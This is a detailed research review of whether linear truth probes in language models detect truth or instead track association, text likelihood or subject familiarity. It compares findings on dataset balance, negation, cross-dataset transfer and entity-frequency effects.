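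Suppose a truth direction is the sum of two perpendicular parts, t and a, and that adding "not" to a statement leaves t unchanged but reverses the sign of a. Affirmative statements then give the direction t + a, and negated ones give t − a. These two directions are roughly opposite if a is much longer than t, perpendicular if the two parts are equally long, and nearly the same if t is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association and later layers a more abstract feature. In Vicidomini's model, the cosine between the two directions was −0.415, which would make a about 1.6 times as long as t.

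The part that reverses need not be association, though. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, describes a two-dimensional representation of truth in which one dimension depends on polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated). A model could first compute whether Paris is in France and only later account for the "not". The result of that first step would be the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", just as association is, so the reversal can't distinguish that result from association.

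Training a new probe on negated statements doesn't rule out reliance on association either. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a non-linear probe on negated statements and found that negation did not lower its AUROC. A probe that relied on association would also pass this test, because training would reverse its sign.

### The "likely" dataset

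To test whether their probes merely detected probable text, Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset called "likely". It contains 10,000 non-factual passages of up to 100 tokens, which LLaMA-13B generated without a prompt. Each passage ends with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. One passage is a blurb for a market study of women's and girls' sweaters, and another is a programming question about Django. A probe trained on this dataset can learn to distinguish likely endings from unlikely ones, but the passages contain no true or false claims for it to learn from.

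These probes were accurate on the Spanish vocabulary statements, where probable text is nearly always true. On other datasets, especially those where probable text tends to be false, they did worse than guessing. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent information about truth beyond the text's plausibility.

This is good evidence that general text probability isn't the full explanation, but weaker evidence against association. The 100th most likely ending to a blurb about sweaters may be odd because of its grammar or topic. A model could represent that oddness along one direction and the link between Beijing and China along another. A probe trained on "likely" would then miss the association.

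Another experiment casts some doubt on the control. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish vocabulary statements and measured how far the model's output moved from "false" to "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, the difference-in-means direction from "likely" scored 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the direction from cities. For the opposite change, from "true" to "false", it scored only 0.27, compared with 0.89 for cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish dataset may be responsible, but they list the result among their unanswered questions.

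*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which trains truth probes by Marks and Tegmark's method, still lists coherence and likelihood among what these probes may detect instead of belief. But it finds that one kind of plausibility has its own direction. A probe that separates claims people believed in a past era from claims that were false even by that era's standards is nearly perpendicular to the truth probe.

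### How familiarity can set the size of the signal

Familiarity could also multiply the truth signal instead of adding to it. The following toy model is only an illustration, but it shows why balancing the subjects would not remove this effect. Let

x = k(s)·y·θ + noise

where y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, θ is the truth direction, and k(s) is larger for more familiar subjects. The noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ in every direction.

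A probe that measures x along θ gives an average score of +k‖θ‖ for true statements and −k‖θ‖ for false ones, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. It misclassifies a statement when noise pushes the score past zero, so its accuracy is Φ(k‖θ‖/σ). Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean.

| Signal-to-noise ratio, k‖θ‖/σ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
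| 2 | 98% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.64 |

Familiarity alone still has an AUROC of 0.5 here, because k(s) is the same for both statements about a subject. Truth determines which side of the boundary a statement lies on, and familiarity how far from it the statement tends to be. In a balanced dataset, μ⁺ − μ⁻ equals twice the average k(s) times θ, so famous and obscure subjects give the same direction. A probe trained on famous cities could therefore find the right direction and still do little better than guessing on obscure towns.

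*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a possible mechanism for separating true from false statements. In a very small transformer trained on artificial data, the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute had approximately opposite values along one direction, so they cancelled when a statement paired the two. A wrong attribute generally left a remainder. A model can only do this for attributes it has memorised, so a subject that was rare in its training data should produce a weaker signal.

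Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are consistent with this. A single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact. Qwen correctly completed only 32% of 200 sampled CounterFact prompts, although this probably understates its knowledge because each answer had to appear within eight tokens. The two AUROCs correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 1.1 and 0.6 in the toy model.

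Missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop, because CounterFact also covers more kinds of fact. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the AUROC of a single direction fell to 0.638, while a probe that could use all the activations still reached 0.841. Much of the truth information was evidently still in the activations, but not along one shared direction.

Haller and colleagues kept the facts the same but made the wording less familiar by adding typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. Their probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, but the scores fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on the altered text, so a mismatch between training and test data doesn't fully explain the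 drop. It suggests that true and false statements become harder to separate in the activations themselves.

But the truth signal was not more robust for familiar topics in their experiments. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, some topics with low perplexity, such as US history, quickly lost the separation between true and false statements, while electrical engineering kept more of it despite having higher perplexity. Translation into French or Spanish also lowered AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity. These results concern topics and wording rather than individual entities, but they are evidence against the idea that more exposure always gives a stronger truth signal.

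### What each explanation predicts

If a researcher trains a probe on balanced, affirmative statements about famous entities, the probe's behavior on new kinds of statements should depend on what it detects.

| Test | If it detects truth | If it detects association | If it detects subject familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about tail entities | Separates them if the model knows the facts; otherwise AUROC near 0.5 | Separates them if the model links the correct pairs; otherwise AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC of 0.5, since both statements about a subject get the same score |
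| Negated statements about famous entities | AUROC well above 0.5 | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC of 0.5 |
| Plausible errors about famous subjects, such as Obama being born in Chicago | Low scores if the model knows the fact | High scores | The same score as a true statement about the subject |

Testing a probe on rarely mentioned entities is a poor way to tell whether it detects truth or association. If a town seldom appears in a model's training data, the model has probably learned few facts about it and only a weak association with its country, so the probe's accuracy should fall whichever it detects. Negated statements are a better test, though a probe whose output doesn't change when "not" is added may still be detecting whether the model represents the rest of the sentence as true. Plausible false statements avoid this problem because they need no negation, but the researcher has to confirm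 that the model can give the correct answer.

Measuring familiarity by the probability of the object blurs these categories. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this measure and reports that object probabilities are generally highest for true and false statements, followed by fictional statements and then synthetic ones, which contain invented names. This probability depends on the whole statement up to the object, so it reflects both subject familiarity and association.

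### Where the balance fails

The argument from balance depends on each subject having both a true and a false statement. The Spanish words don't have such pairs, but Marks and Tegmark assigned correct and incorrect translations at random, so any correlation between a word's familiarity and the truth of its statement is due to chance. With 177 true and 177 false statements, a score based only on the subject would typically have an AUROC within about 0.03 of 0.5.

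CommonClaim, the set of claims by GPT-3, has neither pairs nor random assignment. Marks and Tegmark removed surplus true claims until there were equal numbers of true and false ones, but this doesn't ensure that the subjects are equally familiar in both classes. If GPT-3 made more mistakes about obscure subjects, familiarity would still predict the labels.

Azaria and Mitchell's tables usually provide both true and false statements about an entity, but their rule for choosing false values can make a value more common in true statements than in false ones. Suppose nine in ten elements are solids. "Solid" would end 90% of the true statements about an element's standard state, but only about 10% of the false ones, because a solid element can't receive "solid" as its false value. Scoring statements only by whether they end in "solid" would give an AUROC of about 0.9. Azaria and Mitchell tested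 on topics left out of training, which makes such a cue hard to exploit, but a probe trained and tested on elements alone could use it.

Their scientific facts have a different problem. ChatGPT wrote an opposite for each fact, so most subjects appear in both true and false statements. But the true statements repeat familiar claims, and the false ones, such as "Ice sinks in water due to its higher density", contradict them. A probe that detects how familiar the whole claim is will therefore nearly always agree with the label.

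The balance fails most seriously when a model writes the statements itself. The model usually gives one answer to each question, and that answer is more likely to be correct if the subject is well known. Cheang and colleagues found that the share of correct answers rose from 5% for the least popular third of subjects to 52% for the most popular third, although errors driven by association also became more common. If those two groups were the same size, a score based only on the subject's group would separate correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of about 0.79.

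Equal numbers of true and false answers would not fix this. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, of which human judges labeled 48.6% true. Their classifier labeled about 70% true, which they say may indicate that it accepts any sentence that seems plausible. Its AUROC was at best 0.76, and a stricter threshold raised its accuracy from 64% to 71%.

A probe can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model writes its answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations at the end of trivia questions. On new questions about which country a city is in, the probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 across six models. They could not have been judging whether an answer was true, because the models had not yet written one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the signal as confidence.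 Among one model's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest and those for the actors Jim Carter and David Keith scored lowest. We would expect this pattern if the probe tracked familiarity, though the evidence is only a handful of names.

Some of this predictive power doesn't require access to the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict from the question alone whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. It was highest on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, where a probe of LLaMA's own activations reached 0.89. When the training and test sets covered different subject areas, the encoder's AUROC fell to 0.58 and the probe's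 to 0.70. Most of the encoder's success therefore came from learning which subject areas LLaMA was good at, but the probe still used some information that the question alone did not provide.

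## How does an entity's frequency in training text change what a model encodes?

Models recall more facts about entities that appear often in their training text, and their activations for these entities also differ. When a subject and its object often appear together, the model's mapping from subject to object tends to be closer to linear. A simple probe can also distinguish famous entities from obscure or invented ones before the model writes an answer. The studies behind these findings did not test truth probes, but both differences in activations could affect how well a truth probe works.

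### Recall of common and rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model, one with the documents relevant to a sample of questions and one without them. Removing the documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that had many of them.

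Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the number of documents about the subject nor the number about the answer predicted accuracy.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found a similar pattern with page views, using the 14,000 questions in PopQA. The correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for the much smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B. Larger models gained mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo 6B answered 15% correctly and GPT-3 only 19%.

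Questions about which country something is in were an exception. Accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity, probably because models can often guess the country from the name. A model that knows nothing about Świętochłowice could still guess from the spelling that it is in Poland. Statements about cities are therefore a poor test of the effects of obscurity, since a probe could stay accurate on towns the model doesn't know.

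Newer models encode far more facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and compared facts from the most viewed fifth of pages (popular) with facts from the least viewed fifth (rare). Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. When it had to answer immediately, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason first cut this gap from 21 points to 12.5.

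For the strongest models, obscurity mostly makes a stored fact harder to retrieve, at least for facts that appear on Wikipedia. Researchers usually run truth probes on much smaller models, which often don't encode the fact at all. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts in its 1-billion-parameter version and 23% in its 27-billion-parameter version.

Recall may also understate what a truth probe can use, because a statement already contains the object. Calderon and colleagues found that most models struggled to answer reversed questions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. But when the models could choose from a list of answers, they did at least about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. If the same is true of rare facts, a probe could correctly classify some statements that the model could not have completed.

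The effect on errors varies between models. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the relevant facts about the least documented entities and 39% about the best documented, but the share of its claims that were correct barely changed. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct claims rose from 51% to 63%.

### Frequency as a substitute for the answer

A model can also answer a question using an entity's frequency instead of a fact about it. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models on ordinary text mixed with comparisons of countries and people. One of their example questions is whether France or Brazil is larger. France is mentioned about 212 million times in the training data and Brazil 67 million, so a model that chooses the more frequent name would wrongly answer France.

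Early in training, the models chose the more frequent name. They then favoured whichever name came first or last in the question, and learned the right answers only if the data contained enough comparisons. When Chan and colleagues selected training text that mentioned every country about equally often, the early preference for frequent names weakened and the models learned the task sooner. This is good evidence that frequency caused the preference, although the selection also changed the text's topics.

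OLMo-2 32B, a larger model trained only on natural text, went through the stages in largely the same order. At its earliest public checkpoint, frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the tasks. These included eight of the nine versions where the task was to pick the smaller value, for which the more frequent name is usually wrong. In the small models, the preference for the more frequent name never quite disappeared.

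Comparing countries by area would be risky in a truth dataset. How often a country is mentioned correlates with its area at 0.62, so the subjects of true statements such as "Brazil is larger than Luxembourg" would tend to be mentioned more often than the subjects of false ones. Including both orders would not help, because the reversed statement is false and its subject is usually the less-mentioned country.

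### Linear relational embeddings

To complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", a model passes its activations over the name through many non-linear layers. For some relations, a single linear map closely approximates this computation. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such maps are more common for facts that appear often in training.

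They used a method called a linear relational embedding, following earlier work by Evan Hernandez and colleagues. Let s be the activation over the subject in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the object. Write F for the computation that turns s into o. Close to one particular subject sᵢ,

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the matrix Jᵢ, called the Jacobian, gives the change in each number of o for a small change in each number of s. Averaging over eight subjects gives one map for the whole relation:

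o ≈ Ws + b, with W = mean of Jᵢ and b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The same W and b must then work for musicians who were not among the eight. Merullo and colleagues also rescale W for each relation because the averaged slopes are usually too small.

Each map gets two scores, faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map leads to the same object as the full model. To test causality, the researchers use the map in reverse to work out what change to the activation over "Miles Davis" should make the model predict "guitar". They then make that change and check whether the prediction switches. The study relies mainly on causality, since a map can score well on faithfulness just because the model predicts the same word for nearly every subject.

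Merullo and colleagues fitted maps for about two dozen factual relations in two OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion parameters) and in GPT-J (6 billion). For OLMo, they counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight points in training. For GPT-J, they used counts from its complete training corpus, the Pile.

Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with mentions of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. Relations that passed the co-occurrence threshold early in training already had good maps by then. The smallest model had the highest threshold, but three models are too few to establish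 a rule about size.

These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so an individual city or company does not have to reach them. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain any model on altered text, so the correlations do not prove that frequency creates the linear structure. For commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation was only 0.42, perhaps because a model can learn these facts from text that does not name both terms.

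A model can know the facts in a relation without having a good linear map for that relation. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality of its map was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training text about 21 times on average. A good map also doesn't show that the model knows each fact, since maps fitted to examples the model got wrong worked about as well as maps fitted to examples it got right.

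The maps can also help estimate how often a name appears in private training text. On relations it had not been trained on, a predictor that used the quality of the maps estimated the frequency of objects to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, much better than one that used the model's output probabilities. This method might help check how often the standard datasets' objects appear in the training text of Llama or Gemma, but individual estimates can be far off. GPT-J's training text mentions Princess Diana 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 mentions from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

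### What the thresholds mean for cities and companies

Of the five relations that Merullo and colleagues highlight, a country's largest city had the best linear map at the end of training and the relation about stars had the worst, with a company's headquarters and chief executive in between. Truth-probe datasets use similar relations, such as which country a city is in. Most cities of half a million people have probably appeared with their countries thousands of times in training text, so the standard datasets probably consist largely of facts that have a good linear map.

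Such a map turns a subject into an expected object, and each relation has its own map. It therefore differs from a truth direction, which is supposed to be the same for statements about cities and statements about Spanish words. The map for cities would produce something close to "France" from "Paris" whether the statement named France or Peru. To judge the statement, the model would still have to compare the expected country with the stated one.

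A toy example shows how the quality of a model's map from places to countries could affect a truth probe. Suppose the vector for France is (1, 0), the vector for Peru is (0, 1), and the map sends Paris to (1, 0). If a statement's score is the dot product of the mapped vector and the stated country's vector, "Paris is in France" scores 1 and "Paris is in Peru" scores 0. For an obscure French town, a poorer map might give (0.6, 0.4), so the two scores would be 0.6 and 0.4. The true statement still scores higher, but the difference is 0.2 instead of 1, so a little noise could reverse the order. Whether models judge statements this way is an open question.

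Statements about which constellation a star is in would be a useful test, because OLMo 7B usually gives the right constellation but lacks a good linear map from stars to constellations. If a probe trained on statements about cities failed on these statements, missing knowledge would not fully explain the failure. The probe might depend on a kind of structure that models form mainly for pairs that often appear together in training text.

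### How finely can a probe measure familiarity?

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether activations reflect degrees of familiarity or only the difference between real and invented names. The dataset has 1,440 names of Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type has 60 invented names and 300 real ones, which are divided into ten equal groups by Polish Wikipedia page views. A truth dataset could group its entities the same way.

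Brzezinka gave twelve models a one-sentence question about each name, recorded the activations at the question's last token, and trained a linear probe to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views for real entities only.

| Model family | Language focus | Parameters (billions) | Correlation with page views |
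|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Polish | 1.5, 4.5, 7, 11 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.44, 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Adapted to Polish | 4, 8, 12 | 0.29, 0.36, 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 | Multilingual | 4, 12 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 1.7, 4, 14 | 0.08, −0.01, 0.11 |

The two larger PLLuM models provide the most informative comparison, because their developers built them by training existing models further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in its Polish version, and from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in its Polish version. The additional Polish text is the likely reason, since the architecture and size stayed the same.

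Gemma 4 and Qwen3 may still encode degrees of familiarity despite their low correlations. Polish page views may be a poor guide to how often these people appeared in the models' training text, and most of them may be about equally obscure to the models. Qwen3 14B gave correct answers only 16% of the time even for the most popular group, compared with 68% for Bielik 11B. For other entities, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found correlations of 0.51 to 0.85 between page views and the probability that each of 22 models assigned to an entity's name. This probability doesn't depend on a probe, but it may also reflect how common the words in the name are.

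Spelling could explain some of the probe's success. In the largest model of each family, Brzezinka's probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but a classifier given only the sequences of letters reached 0.79. The invented names have about as many tokens as the real ones, but they may still contain unusual combinations of letters. The twelve models also come from only four families, whose members share training data and methods. All the names are Polish, and the size of the correlations may be quite different for English names.

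### Familiarity is not reliability

The probe in the companion study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, recognised famous names almost perfectly at every model size, but the models described famous athletes far less reliably. From the smallest model to the largest, all five answers were correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. More lenient grading raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

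Within the famous group, Brzezinka found no reliable way to separate correct answers from false ones using these activations. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model, but others did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. All of these results are imprecise because the study included only 42 athletes. Still, a model's activations can clearly mark a name as familiar even when the model lacks the information to describe the person accurately.

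This study also controls better for odd spelling. The probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so the odd spelling of invented names can't be the main explanation. It also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, though the models should encode almost nothing about either group. This second result is probably due to spelling, or to the real names appearing occasionally in the training text.

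Familiarity probes trained on one type of entity usually worked on other types, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 depending on the model. The large drops all involved cities, for which the question began with "what is" instead of "who is". For example, a probe trained on cities reached only 0.64 on athletes in the 7-billion-parameter model. A small change in wording can make transfer look much worse, even for a signal as strong as familiarity. When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers were almost perfect on cities, though probes trained on cities still reached only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers.

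### Directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a small number of directions chosen from a large learned set. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they found some directions that were active almost only on known entities and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The same directions separated known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs, most clearly in the middle layers.

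Rare strings are unlikely to explain all of this. In Gemma 2 2B, a direction for unknown entities is active on "Turquoise Submarine" when it is presented as the title of a Beatles song, and a direction for known entities is active on "Yellow Submarine", although both titles consist of ordinary words. The directions for unknown entities were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

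Changing these directions alters the model's behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity direction in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question in their test. Brzezinka found a similar effect with one familiarity direction in Gemma 4 12B. Steering the model towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies for them instead.

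The effect on attention is more important for truth probes. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention components that carry a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities, and strengthening the known-entity direction increased it. Familiarity may therefore affect how much information about the subject reaches a truth probe.

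Cheang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that frequent entities tend to produce longer activation vectors. Both effects could make the truth signal stronger for familiar subjects without changing its direction. But the attention experiments used prompts that stop before the object, so the size of the effect on a complete true or false statement is unknown.

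## Could shared familiarity explain why probes transfer between datasets?

Shared familiarity cannot explain the strongest transfer results. Probes trained on comparisons of number words or on simple sums work on statements about cities and Spanish words. Some also work on negated statements, for which association gives the wrong answer. But nearly all of these tests use only facts the model has learned, so a probe could pass them and still fail on obscure entities.

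### From five topics to a sixth

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. As a baseline, they trained an identical classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The table shows their accuracies at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and layer 20 of OPT-6.7B, the best on average of the five layers they tried in each model. Guessing would give 50%.

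| Held-out topic | Llama-2-7B | OPT-6.7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 81% | 54% |
| Inventions | 89% | 73% | 55% |
| Companies | 87% | 81% | 55% |
| Scientific facts | 83% | 68% | 53% |
| Animals | 78% | 61% | 52% |
| Chemical elements | 69% | 62% | 56% |
| Average | 83% | 71% | 54% |

BERT's low scores make a simple wording cue unlikely. If a few words or phrases marked true statements in every topic, the classifier could probably have found them in BERT's vectors too.

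Subject familiarity doesn't explain how the topics rank by accuracy. Hydrogen, silver and the zebra are far more familiar than Oranjestad or the inventor Narinder Singh Kapany, yet elements and animals have the lowest accuracies in both models. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the models' training text contains a lot about cities and companies but less about elements and animals, apart from the very common ones. For elements, the shortage seems more likely to be of text about particular attributes than about the elements themselves. The training text must mention silver many times, but its group in the periodic table far less often.

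A rough calculation shows how much knowledge the model would have to lack. Suppose the model knows a share k of the facts in a topic, and the probe is always right about those and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

For this explanation to hold, Llama 2 would need to have learned 84% of the city facts but only 39% of the element facts. These percentages are plausible for a model of its size, but Azaria and Mitchell didn't ask the models for the facts, so the explanation remains untested.

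The results for other layers fit this explanation, since probing a better layer can't help if the model never learned the facts. At Llama 2's last layer, accuracy is 67% for companies, 67% for inventions and 68% for elements. At layer 16, accuracy is about 20 points higher for companies and inventions, but only one point higher for elements.

The transfer results also fit a different explanation, in which the probe partly detects mismatches between names and countries. When Azaria and Mitchell held out cities, their training data still paired inventors and companies with countries. Cities, inventors and companies have the highest accuracies in both models, while elements and animals share almost no objects with the other topics.

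A model can also judge many of these pairs from the spelling of the name, as with Świętochłowice. *How High Is 0.6?* predicted the coordinates of places around the world from the letter sequences in their names, explaining 61% of the variation.

Element statements may be harder for other reasons. Pairing a city with a random wrong country usually produces an obvious error, such as placing Baghdad in China, whereas "Indium is in the Lanthanide group" names a plausible group for a metal. Statements about atomic numbers end in digits, unlike most statements in the other topics. For animals, the templates produce some odd sentences, such as the true statement "The llama has a diet of herbivore", and a probe that is sensitive to fluency might classify them as false.

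An example from Azaria and Mitchell shows that unfamiliar wording can lower a true statement's score. Their OPT classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99 and "Kevin Durant is a baseball player" a score of 0.0001. The subject's fame can't explain this difference, since both statements are about Durant. But the classifier gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which Azaria and Mitchell label true because they take "basketeer" to be a rare word for a basketball player.

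All six topics consist almost entirely of affirmative statements, and in each the true value is usually the one more closely associated with the subject. We would therefore expect high accuracy on a new topic whether the probe detects association or truth.

### From number words to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark provide a harder test of the familiarity explanation. They trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about number words and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes were more than 95% accurate in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B with all three training methods they tried. Number words aren't named entities, and the two kinds of statement have no subjects or objects in common.

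The "larger than" statements alone would be a poor training set, because statements that begin with "ninety-nine" are always true and those that begin with "fifty-one" are always false. Scoring each statement only by the size of its first number would give an AUROC of about 0.83, so anything that varies with the size of a number, including how often its name occurs in text, could help a probe.

Adding the "smaller than" statements removes this cue entirely, because each of the 45 number words is then the subject of 44 true statements and 44 false ones. How often two number words occur together in text also has no relation to the label. For example, "sixty-one" and "seventy-four" appear together in four statements, two true and two false. A probe trained on the combined set therefore can't have learned to use subject familiarity or this kind of association between words.

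*How High Is 0.6?* compares four of Marks and Tegmark's probe results with those of a classifier that uses only sequences of words and letters, without access to a language model. The classifier trains on the same source data as the probe. The probes use the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
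|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the first two rows, the probes are nearly perfect even though the wording doesn't help them. The first row still has one possible explanation other than truth, which is that the probe detects predictable endings. Such a probe could work on both datasets, because a model may assign higher probability to true comparisons than to false ones, and the probability of a statement about Spanish words almost perfectly predicts whether it is true.

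A preference for probable text can't explain the result in the second row, because true negated statements about Spanish words tend to be improbable, and a probe with that preference would get most of them wrong. Association between a city and a country can't explain it either, because each pair appears in the training data once in a true statement and once in a false one. For example, "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false, and "The city of Baghdad is not in China" is true.

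Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the city data raised probes' average accuracy on other datasets, mainly by improving results on negated statements about Spanish words. The added statements introduced no new cities or countries, so the entities were no more familiar than before. The improvement must have come from breaking the link between whether a city and country are associated and whether the statement is true.

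The probes in the other two rows were trained without this balance. After training on "larger than", the Llama-2-13B probe was wrong on 93% of the "smaller than" statements. It had evidently learned whether the larger number came first instead of whether the statement was true. The Llama-2-70B probe had close to chance accuracy. On negated cities, the Llama-2-70B probe trained only on affirmative statements partly reversed true and false, an exception to Marks and Tegmark's general finding that probes transfer better in larger models.

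Familiarity alone does not easily explain that general finding. In Llama-2-7B, statements about numbers cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty". In Llama-2-13B, the two kinds of comparison separate true from false in opposite directions, and in Llama-2-70B they do so in the same direction. All three models were trained on the same text, so the number words appeared equally often in their training. The models differ in how much they could learn from that text.

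Some evidence also suggests that the models use the directions that transfer. In Llama-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of Spanish vocabulary statements along the direction learned from both kinds of number comparison. On a scale where 1 is the full difference between the model's outputs for true and false statements, the shift scored 0.66 for turning "false" into "true" and 1.03 for the reverse. In Llama-2-13B, the same shift scored only 0.26 and 0.53, even though the probe classified 97% of the Spanish statements correctly. High transfer accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the model relies heavily on the probe's direction.

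The most relevant tests for named entities use company statements and CounterFact, the set with the least famous subjects. Marks and Tegmark plotted Llama-2-13B's activations and found that the direction along which city statements vary most also separated true from false statements in these messier datasets. Wording alone can't explain much of this separation, since a wording-only classifier reaches just 53% on either dataset, even when trained on that dataset.

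These tests still don't establish how probes handle statements about obscure subjects. Some of the company statements end with a country, as the city statements do. Marks and Tegmark also didn't check which of the CounterFact facts each model knew, so a mistake about Olaus Rudbeck could be due to either the model or the probe.

### The same cities with a different task

Poulis and colleagues used arithmetic as well as cities, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", with false answers that were off by at most ten. At layer 25, its AUROC averaged 0.96 across plain city statements, negated ones, and ones joined by "and".

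Given this average, the probe's AUROC on negated statements must have been at least 0.86, even if it was perfect on the other two kinds. A probe that detected association would score below 0.5 on negated statements. The arithmetic data contained no cities and no instance of the word "not", so the probe can't have learned about either in training. Among these results, this is the strongest evidence against both subject familiarity and association.

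Poulis and colleagues also found the opposite case, where transfer fails even though the entities stay the same. They took a probe trained on plain city statements and tested it on sentences that list five cities and state how many are in a given country. The cities and countries come from the same data, but the probe did much worse. Even a probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the truth of the longer statements, but in a form the other probes couldn't use.

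The counting statements are longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length may contribute. But unfamiliar entities can't be the cause. Transfer seems to depend more on how a model works out whether a statement is true than on which entities it mentions. Perhaps these probes detect whether the end of a statement agrees with something the model can recall or compute in about one step. Marks and Tegmark similarly list "accurate factual recall" among the concepts that a model might represent instead of truth.

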